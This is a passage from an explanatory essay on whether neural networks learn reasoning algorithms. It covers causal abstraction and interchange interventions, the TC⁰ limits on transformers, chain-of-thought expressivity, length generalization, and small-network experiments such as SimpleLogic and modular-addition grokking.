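Block's imagined machine and a person can give the same replies by quite different means. The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the now-standard way of describing this difference in his book *Vision* (1982). His computational level is what a system works out, such as the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level is how the system represents the numbers and the steps it takes to reach the sum. The lowest level is the hardware. A cash register and a child with a pencil both add, but the register may work in binary while the child works in decimal and carries digits.

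Take the puzzle from the first section, in which the given facts are p and q, the rules are "if p then r", "if r and q then s" and "if s then t", and the question is whether t follows. At least three methods solve it:

- Forward chaining starts from p and q and adds r, s and t in turn.
- Backward chaining starts from t, finds a rule that concludes it, and checks that rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches the given facts.
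- Exhaustive checking lists the eight combinations of true and false for r, s and t. The rules exclude seven of them, and t is true in the one that remains.

These methods give the same answer to every puzzle of this kind, so they are the same at the computational level and differ only at the algorithmic level. A test score is evidence about the computational level, so it doesn't settle whether a model has a learned algorithm, which is a claim about the algorithmic level.

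Block's machine only looks up stored replies, so it takes no reasoning steps. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, and that the only intelligence the machine exhibits is that of the programmers who wrote its replies.

In a small version of the problem, the three rules stay fixed and the given facts can be any selection from p, q, r and s. t follows in eleven of the sixteen possible selections. A table with sixteen lines gives the same answers as forward chaining on all of them. A shortcut that answers yes whenever t is the conclusion of some rule gets eleven right and five wrong. Testing all sixteen puzzles can therefore distinguish forward chaining from the shortcut, but not from the table.

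Tables become impractical once the rules can vary too. Five letters allow 75 different rules, if each has at least one condition and does not repeat its conclusion among its conditions. That makes 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, possible sets of rules. A network that does well on a random sample of these has not stored all the answers, but it may still be using heuristics that work on most of the sample.

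### Matching a rock to a program

Looking inside a system to determine which algorithm it runs requires a standard for implementation, the relation between a physical system and an algorithm it carries out. On an early, simple view, a system implements a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose a rock warms in the sun for four seconds, and its physical state is different each second. If we label the successive states "p, q", "p, q, r", "p, q, r, s" and "p, q, r, s, t", the rock has passed through the states of forward chaining in the right order. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure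 as the program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the user had left out p, forward chaining would have stopped at once. Nothing about the rock corresponds to leaving out p, and the labels don't determine what the rock would have done. Chalmers found this requirement too weak on its own for programs whose states have no parts, because someone could match any such program without inputs to an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial. He therefore also required that the parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts affect one another as the program specifies. By this standard, a system that implements forward chaining needs one part that records whether r is known and another that records whether s is known, and the first must influence the second.

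### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give this idea a mathematical form. They describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a function that computes each variable from others. For the puzzle, let p, q and s₀ record whether the user gave p, q and s as facts, and let r, s and t record whether the procedure ends up knowing each statement:

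r = p
s = s₀ or (r and q)
t = s

To intervene on a model is to override one of these functions, for example by setting r to "not known" whatever p is. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if interventions on the two always have matching effects:

τ(result of running N with change i) = result of running A with change ω(i)

Here i is a change to the network's internal states, ω translates it into a change to the algorithm's variables, and τ translates the network's states into values of those variables. Changing the network and then translating the result should give the same values as translating the change first and then running the algorithm with that change.

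*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this equation can hold without each variable having its own place in the network. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of neurons. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of numbers and computes whether the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both neurons are zero only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair match".

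The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces one of the network's internal states with the corresponding state from a run on another input.

1. Run the network with p and q as the given facts. It answers that t follows.
2. Run it again with only q, and record the state that supposedly stands for r. In this run r is not known.
3. Repeat the first run, but put in the recorded state for r and let the rest of the network carry on from there.
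4. Check the answer. If the network implements the algorithm, the answer should change to "not derivable", even though p is still in the input.

A single change of answer is weak evidence, because almost any damage might cause it. The algorithm also predicts when the answer should change the other way and when it should stay the same:

| Facts in the original run | Original answer | Facts in the run that supplies r | Predicted answer after the swap |
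|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | yes | q | no |
| q | no | p, q | yes |
| p, q, s | yes | q | yes |
| none | no | p | no |

In the third row the answer stays the same because the user gave s directly. A network that answered no whenever someone tampered with it would fail the second and third rows. A network that used the shortcut would answer yes throughout, because the shortcut depends only on the rule "if s then t", which all these puzzles contain. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts. Even a perfect score here would not distinguish forward from backward chaining, because in both, t depends on s and s depends on r.

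In trained networks, single neurons rarely correspond to single variables. Suppose the sum of two neurons encodes "r is known", with 4 meaning known and 0 meaning not known, and the second neuron minus the first encodes something else. The neurons hold (3, 1) in the original run and (−2, 2) in the other. Copying only the first neuron from the other run gives a sum of −1, and copying only the second gives 5, but the sum should be 0. The experimenter has to take the sum from the other run and keep the original difference, which gives (1, −1). Taking sums and differences is the same as rotating the axes by 45 degrees, apart from scale.

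An invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in this way is called an alignment map. The experimenter applies the map, swaps some of the new coordinates, and then applies the inverse. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find the "first pair match" variable in any group of neurons in a network trained on the task, but did find it after a rotation. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible turn out as the algorithm predicts. This makes the test practical for trained networks, but it also means that the experimenters are training the map.

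### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

If the map can be any invertible function, the triviality problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map then gives a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including combinations of them, and has five assumptions:

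1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in a sequence. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs never produce the same internal state in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some internal state would make the rest of the network give that answer.
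4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof constructs the map by encoding the whole input in every coordinate, including the one assigned to r. This is possible because only countably many internal states can occur, while a single real number has uncountably many possible values. The coordinate assigned to r then determines the value of r, because r can be computed from the input.

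Now suppose we take the coordinate for r from a run without p, and the other coordinates from a run with p and q. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused internal state. The combination is enough to work out that forward chaining would now answer no. By the third assumption, some internal state makes the network answer no, and there are uncountably many such states, so an unused one is always available. The map sends the combination to one of these unused states, and the network gives the predicted answer. The same construction works for every combination in every layer.

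A network that answered from a stored table would therefore pass if it met the assumptions, but all the chaining would happen in the map. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from examples.

Their experiments on small language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, show that the problem also arises in practice. In the task, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. When the experimenters replace this variable's value with the value from a sentence with the opposite pattern, the answer should switch to the other name.

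The alignment maps were neural networks that could be run in reverse. With these maps, Sutter and colleagues got 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. An accuracy of 100% can therefore come from the map rather than from anything the model has learned.

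The test sentences in this experiment were new, but they reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with one set of names for fitting the map and another for testing it. The map no longer worked on the random model, but it still worked perfectly on the trained one. So the trained model has something the random one lacks, which the original test failed to detect.

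### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to use a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each record whether two inputs are equal. One algorithm first works out "a and b" and "b and c". Another gets the same answers but first works out "b" and "a or c". They trained the network to compute the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and the other scored only about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The result was similar when they trained a network on the second algorithm.

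But a network can store variables in a nonlinear form, and a linear search will miss them. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat a series of symbols. Each vector's direction encoded a symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position in the series, and no linear map can separate the two. They knew of no such case in a pre-trained large language model, though this may be partly because most researchers have looked only for linear representations.

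*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also produce false positives by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone were too weak to reveal meaningful representations in the harder tasks. Sutter and colleagues call the general problem a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

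Geiger and colleagues respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They imagine a circuit for comparing two pairs that computes whether the first pair match and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It never computes whether the second pair match, but a translation can recover that variable by comparing the circuit's two results. However, to imitate a change to "the first pair match", an experimenter would have to replace the function that produces the final answer. They are willing to say that this circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation provides complete control over its behaviour, but they do not think this explains the behaviour well.

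In their view, a good explanation predicts what a system will do with new inputs. Say a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and can tell up from down. If she has the general algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If she fails, what she learned was narrower. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well language models would perform on altered versions of a task.

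Prediction is a better standard than linearity because it does not depend on a guess about how networks store information. But it isn't enough alone, because a map powerful enough to learn forward chaining could do the chaining itself and pass the test on new letters even if the network underneath were random. For a convincing result, researchers should keep the map simple, test it on inputs they didn't use to fit it, and check that the same search fails on an untrained network. If a simple map fails, the algorithm may still be present in a form that the map cannot express.

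### A scale for judging the evidence

What a network learns can range from a stored table to a general procedure. Dividing this range into four grades is enough to compare the findings in later sections.

| Grade | What the system has | Observation that would place it there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored answers | A separate answer for each problem | It is right on problems from its training and no better than guessing on new ones |
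| 2. A collection of heuristics | Shortcuts that work on many problems | It is right on many new problems but regularly wrong where a shortcut and a correct method disagree |
| 3. An algorithm for one task | A procedure that is right throughout the task | It is right on those problems too, and swapping internal states changes its answers as the algorithm predicts, under the precautions above |
| 4. A procedure that works across contents | The same procedure whatever the problem is about | An internal state from a problem about one subject has the predicted effect in a problem about another |

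A network is at grade 2 if it answers the letter puzzles correctly, including new ones, but still gives t as a conclusion after someone removes q. It reaches grade 3 if it handles the missing fact and passes the swaps in the earlier table. A grade 3 network may still fail when the same puzzle is about switches and a lamp, in which case its algorithm works only for letters.

To establish grade 4, an experimenter could take a lamp puzzle in which the first conclusion, such as that the power is on, does not follow from the given facts. The experimenter would then copy the network's state for that conclusion into a letter puzzle, replacing the state for r. If the answer about t changed to "not derivable", the network would be using the same kind of state for both subjects. Solving both puzzles would not establish this, since the network might have learned a separate algorithm for each. Of the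 four grades, grade 4 is the closest to the rule "built into the architecture" that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for inference.

Behavioural tests can rule out a grade more easily than they can establish one. One well-chosen puzzle can expose a shortcut, but a model that answers many puzzles correctly may still be using a shortcut that none of them tested. Block's machine is the extreme case, since it belongs at grade 1 but would pass every behavioural test for grade 4. Changing its internals would reveal the difference, because overwriting one stored reply affects only the conversations that use that entry, whereas damaging the step from s to t in a chaining procedure affects every puzzle that needs that step. Outside researchers without access to a model's weights can usually show only that its behaviour is consistent with grade 3 or 4.

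A system can also be at different grades for different tasks, or for short and long problems. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a network might chain steps correctly at first and then run out of layers. Its procedure would still be more than a heuristic, just as a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can still add. A limit of this kind should cause failures at about the same problem length whatever the subject, while heuristics also fail on short problems if the cues are misleading.

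Experimenters can test reasoning models for an algorithm in one more way, because these models write some of their intermediate results as sentences in the chain of thought. An experimenter can change "r holds" to "r does not hold" in the text and see whether the answer changes, without an alignment map. If the answer stays the same, the model may have corrected the error, or it may have computed the answer in its internal states without using the text.

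## Mathematical proofs about what a transformer can compute

A proof about transformers can show whether any setting of the weights makes the network carry out a given procedure. If no setting does, no amount of training will produce one. If a suitable setting exists, training may still result in different weights that do well on the training text in some other way.

### The limit on a single forward pass

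Theorists usually study transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of simple gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and puts out a single zero or one. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- There is one circuit for each input length n, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays below the same limit for every n.
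- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority. A majority gate outputs one if more than half of its inputs are one. Apart from NOT, a gate can have any number of inputs.

Theorists usually also require that one simple program can generate the circuit for any input length n. Otherwise, someone could build different answers into the circuit for each length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if a transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text, a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. That is enough bits to number every position in the text; a million tokens require 20. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how such proofs work. For each operation in a layer, such as multiplication or addition, the theorist builds a small circuit that does the same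 thing, and then connects these circuits. The majority gates are necessary because attention averages over up to n positions. The number of layers does not depend on n, so the depth of the whole circuit doesn't either.

A transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits has a tighter limit, AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether most of the digits in a long binary string are ones. Using more bits doesn't help much. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to far more precise arithmetic than anyone could use in practice.

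TC⁰ circuits probably can't decide what follows from a set of facts and if–then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem as Horn-clause satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of such facts and rules can all be true together. The two problems are equivalent because a statement t follows from the facts and rules exactly when adding "t is false" would contradict them. Horn-clause satisfiability is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that they can, but nobody has proved that they can't.

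The result also applies only to inputs above some length, and it does not establish what that length is. A large model might therefore solve in one pass every puzzle that fits on a page. The result does not exclude a heuristic that is right on most long puzzles, because it concerns only networks that are right on all of them.

### Three layers or three written steps

In the puzzle from the first section, forward chaining takes three rounds to get from p and q to t. Suppose the text lists the facts first and then the rules in order, since each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The most obvious way to build forward chaining into a transformer uses one layer per round:

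1. In the first layer, the position of "if p then r" attends to the facts, finds p, and marks r as known.
2. In the second layer, the position of "if r and q then s" finds both r and q, and marks s as known.
3. In the third layer, the position of "if s then t" finds s, and marks t as known.

Built this way, a network with 100 layers would get halfway through a chain of 200 rules.

Some puzzles that take many rounds can be solved with fewer layers than rounds. If every rule has one condition and every letter leads to only one other, a layer can join "if a then b" and "if b then c" into "if a then c". The next layer can join two of these longer rules, so the distance doubles with each layer. Three layers link letters eight steps apart, and ten layers link letters about a thousand steps apart. But the number of layers still has to grow with the length of the chain, and the method works badly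 for rules with several conditions. To join "if r and q then s" to a rule for r, the network has to keep q as a condition, and the list of conditions can get longer with every join.

With a chain of thought, the network needs only enough layers for one round. The first forward pass writes r, the second reads it and writes s, and the third writes t. The same network can handle a chain of 200 rules by writing 200 conclusions.

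### How much written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more a transformer can compute with different numbers of written steps.

| Written steps | What some transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most digits in a string are ones |
| About log n | Very little more, if anything | None known that needs these steps |
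| About n | Anything a finite automaton can, but nothing that takes much more than n² time | Following a long series of swaps among five cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Deciding what follows from any set of if–then rules |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. For the cups, the states are the 120 possible orders. Most theorists think a forward pass can't follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, but a model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

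Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer given about log n intermediate steps for an input of n tokens can solve only problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory. For a million tokens, that is only about 20 steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a stricter limit, which places such a transformer within TC⁰. A few lines of working therefore don't get it past the limit on a single pass.

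The proof for P shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell, writes a symbol in it, and moves one cell left or right. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol and the move. To find the symbol the head is now reading, the transformer adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step. For example, after the moves right, right and left, the head is one cell to the right of where it started. It was last there at the second step, so the current symbol is the one it wrote then.

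*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, even if its arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction differs slightly from a standard transformer. It divides attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, whereas ordinary attention gives every position at least a small share. They also change which positions attention can see and how the network rescales its vectors. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical. Forward chaining is one of the less demanding cases, because it never has to write more conclusions than there are rules.

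### Turing completeness

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory. Transformers can be Turing-complete only if their chain of thought has no length limit. Proofs that they are Turing-complete have also relied on unrealistic assumptions, with early proofs using infinitely precise numbers and later ones still using attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring positions.

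Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, gave the first proof of Turing-completeness for transformers with softmax attention, the kind that language models use. Softmax attention is good at counting but makes it hard to find the head of a Turing machine on its tape, so they simulated a counter machine instead. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it is as powerful as a Turing machine. If the input is just one letter repeated, their construction needs no information about positions. For arbitrary inputs, they had to add a term to the attention scores that depends on the two positions involved.

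No actual language model is Turing-complete in the strict sense, because its context has a maximum length, just as a laptop has finite memory. Turing completeness is weak evidence about reasoning, because some weights would make a transformer run forward chaining and others would make it run the shortcut that answers yes whenever t is the conclusion of some rule.

### Weights set by hand or by a compiler

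People can also choose a transformer's weights themselves. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. One instruction selects, for each position, the other positions to take values from, and another averages those values. Together these two correspond to attention. Calculations at a single position correspond to the small network in each layer.

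One round of forward chaining is easy to write in this style. At the position of "if p then r", the program selects the earlier positions that contain the letter p and averages a value that is one where the letter is known and zero elsewhere. If the average is above zero, p is known, so the program sets the value for r to one. For a rule with two conditions, the program checks each condition this way and requires both averages to be above zero. It repeats these instructions for every further round, and each repetition becomes another layer.

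RASP began as a way of thinking about transformers. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. The resulting network does what the program specifies, so if the program is a reasoning procedure, the network contains an explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm. Compiled networks are also useful for testing methods of finding algorithms inside networks, because researchers already know which algorithm each one contains.

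In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a more general transformer that reads the description of a TC⁰ circuit together with an input and computes the circuit's output. Its weights stay the same for every circuit, so the person who writes the prompt supplies the algorithm, and the weights contain only a way of executing it.

These examples show that a transformer can contain a reasoning procedure. Researchers have also proved that BERT, an early language model, could implement a logic solver if its weights were set correctly. But someone who writes a RASP program already knows the algorithm, while a model has to learn it from examples during training.

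### LeCun's argument from fixed computation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack the right design for reasoning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he calls their reasoning "very, very primitive" because they spend the same amount of computation on every token. The total computation depends on the length of the answer, not on whether the question is easy, difficult or impossible to answer, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he says that a language model takes a fixed number of steps from input to output, while reasoning can take any number.

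LeCun is right about a model that has to answer at once, and the TC⁰ limit makes his point precise. But a model that does a fixed amount of work per token can do more work in total by writing more tokens before it answers, and with enough of them it can solve any problem in P. A computer processor similarly does a limited amount of work per clock cycle and handles harder problems by running for more cycles. LeCun said in the podcast, recorded before companies released reasoning models, that the total amount of computation grows with the number of tokens. Programmers don't fix the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought in advance, though it isn't guaranteed to be longer for harder problems. This reply to LeCun also holds only if the written steps contribute to the answer, which has to be tested separately.

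Another of LeCun's arguments suggests that long chains of thought will fail. If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and these chances are independent, the probability of staying on course shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. With a 1% chance of error per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun called independence a very strong assumption. It fails if a model can notice a mistake and correct it later, which reasoning models do at least some of the time.

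By 2026 LeCun was putting more weight on search. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a podcast conversation with James Manyika, he said that there is "no search in a pure LLM". Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. This is a reasonable way to separate what a model does from what the system around it does, but it leaves out a model that tries one approach, gives it up and tries another within a single chain of thought, with no separate network to judge the attempts. LeCun also objected that searching through text is extremely wasteful compared with adjusting an abstract representation of the answer. If he is right, language models could still reason, but inefficiently.

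### Which algorithms training is likely to find

More recently, theorists have asked which of the possible algorithms training will find. They usually study length generalization, which is whether a network trained on short inputs also gets longer ones right. A table of stored answers would fail this test, and so would many heuristics.

Most of this work uses C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP that is built around counting. A C-RASP program can check which letter is at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Take the puzzle with its three rules fixed, and let the input be a list of facts of any length, possibly with repetitions. Writing #p for the number of times p has appeared so far, this program decides whether t follows:

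#s > 0 or (#q > 0 and (#p > 0 or #r > 0))

C-RASP has no program for parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, even though parity is in TC⁰. Each additional 1 reverses the answer, and a fixed set of comparisons between counts cannot reproduce an unlimited number of reversals.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects C-RASP to learning through an idealized learner. For each length n, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n and simple by a particular measure. If a problem has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on longer inputs. Real training, however, uses only a sample of the inputs and may not find the simplest solution.

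The predictions have nevertheless held up well in experiments on small, artificial tasks. Transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on if the problem has a C-RASP program. They tend to fail on other problems, including some that they can in principle solve at any length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why. Outside C-RASP, longer inputs require a larger network or larger weights. If training favors simple solutions, it will produce one that works only for the lengths in the training data. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) provides an efficient way to determine whether any problem that a finite automaton can solve has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, accuracy held up well beyond the training length on problems with such a program and quickly collapsed on the others.

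None of these results specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP programs in general. It can be computed for a restricted class of programs, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. The paper also notes that length generalization has only been partial in practice. Transformers trained on inputs of length 50 have generalized to length 150, and others have generalized from 40 to 500, but all of them eventually get worse as inputs get longer. The exponential bound may be too pessimistic for very repetitive inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves a polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form, so that a thousand repetitions of "ab" count as a short input. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) estimates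 how many examples a transformer needs to learn a given C-RASP program, but nobody has yet tested these estimates.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought for a problem using a fixed set of tokens, the problem is in TC⁰. So with a fixed set of tokens, written steps no longer let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰ if the idealized learner must also extend those steps to any length. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, this limit applies to forward chaining. Some weights carry out forward chaining in writing on puzzles of every size, but the idealized learner will not reliably find them with a fixed set of tokens.

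Kraus and colleagues traced the difficulty to copying arbitrary text and finding the most recent value of a variable that changes. For copying, they give each position its own marker token, called a signpost, so the set of tokens has to grow with the problem. For changing values, they write down the old value as well as the new one. If a variable starts at 0, and the text records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, its current value is 1. The model can find this by counting the changes, without looking for the latest one. With both devices, the idealized learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, including one that does forward chaining.

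This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who get both Turing completeness and length generalization from a fixed set of tokens. The two results differ in how the network represents positions. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model with Jiang and colleagues' position scheme. Signposts are not entirely realistic either, since no model has infinitely many tokens. But a real model also has a maximum context length, and it would be enough for the number of signposts to be half that length.

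Kraus and colleagues tested their techniques on small transformers with 25 million weights, trained on problems up to length 30 and tested up to length 60. On parity, recording changes let the networks handle inputs twice as long as the training inputs, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further.

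They also tried the same ideas on three open language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, by changing only the prompts. Adding numbers as signposts generally improved the answers, especially on longer problems. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any working. The models did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". None of the three was a reasoning model, so it remains open whether reinforcement learning leads models to adopt formats like these on their own.

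## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model's training text contains, so it is hard to tell whether a right answer came from a procedure or from a similar example in that text. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a small network on artificial problems that they generate themselves. They then know which problems the network has seen and which shortcuts would work on them, and the network is often small enough for them to examine how it computes its answers.

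### Two samples of the same logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether a network that can represent forward chaining learns it through training. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, are larger versions of the puzzle about t. Each problem uses 5 to 30 statements such as "Alice is happy" and up to four times as many rules, with one to three conditions per rule. The network has to decide whether a given statement follows, which takes at most six rounds of chaining. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer.

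Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that it ran forward chaining at one round per layer. With n layers, such a network solves every SimpleLogic problem that takes up to n − 2 rounds. The standard 12-layer BERT could therefore run ten rounds, and the hand-set version got every problem right.

They then trained BERT on examples instead. Picking problems uniformly at random would have been useless, because over 99.99% of them have 30 statements and 120 rules. So they used two other methods. "Rules first" picks the facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. "Labels first" decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and each supplied 560,000 examples for training and testing. The percentages of right answers were:

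| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Forward chaining would score 100% in every row, because what follows from a set of rules does not depend on how the rules were chosen. Training on both samples together did not fix the problem. The network then scored 95.6% on new six-round problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the labels-first sample, in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

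Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a simple cue, the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes. In the rules-first sample, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. They rebuilt the sample so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. On six-round problems, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the rebuilt sample. A network trained on the rebuilt sample scored 68.1% on the labels-first problems, up from 57.3%.

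Removing this one cue required generating ten times as many problems and throwing most of them away. Removing three cues at once would have required at least 55 times as many. The cues follow from the logic itself rather than from careless data collection.

The trained network is grade 2 on the scale above, a collection of heuristics. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning to reason from data is difficult in general, and that their result extends to other neural networks. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only one architecture, which had to answer in a single pass. They also inferred the network's method from its errors, without examining its internals.

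### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This kind of addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, much as a clock does with 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

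The network soon got all the training pairs right and did badly on the others, as a table of stored answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure behind it, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation:

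1. Turn a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and store the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

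4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is when c is the right answer. For example, with k = 1, consecutive numbers are 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees apart on the circle, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. They add up to 414.2 degrees, or one full turn and 54.2 degrees. The number at 54.2 degrees is 17, which is the right answer because 50 + 80 = 130 = 113 + 17.

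With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. But the network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for which 18 scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five count equally, 18 gets a total of −2.0 and 17 gets 5.

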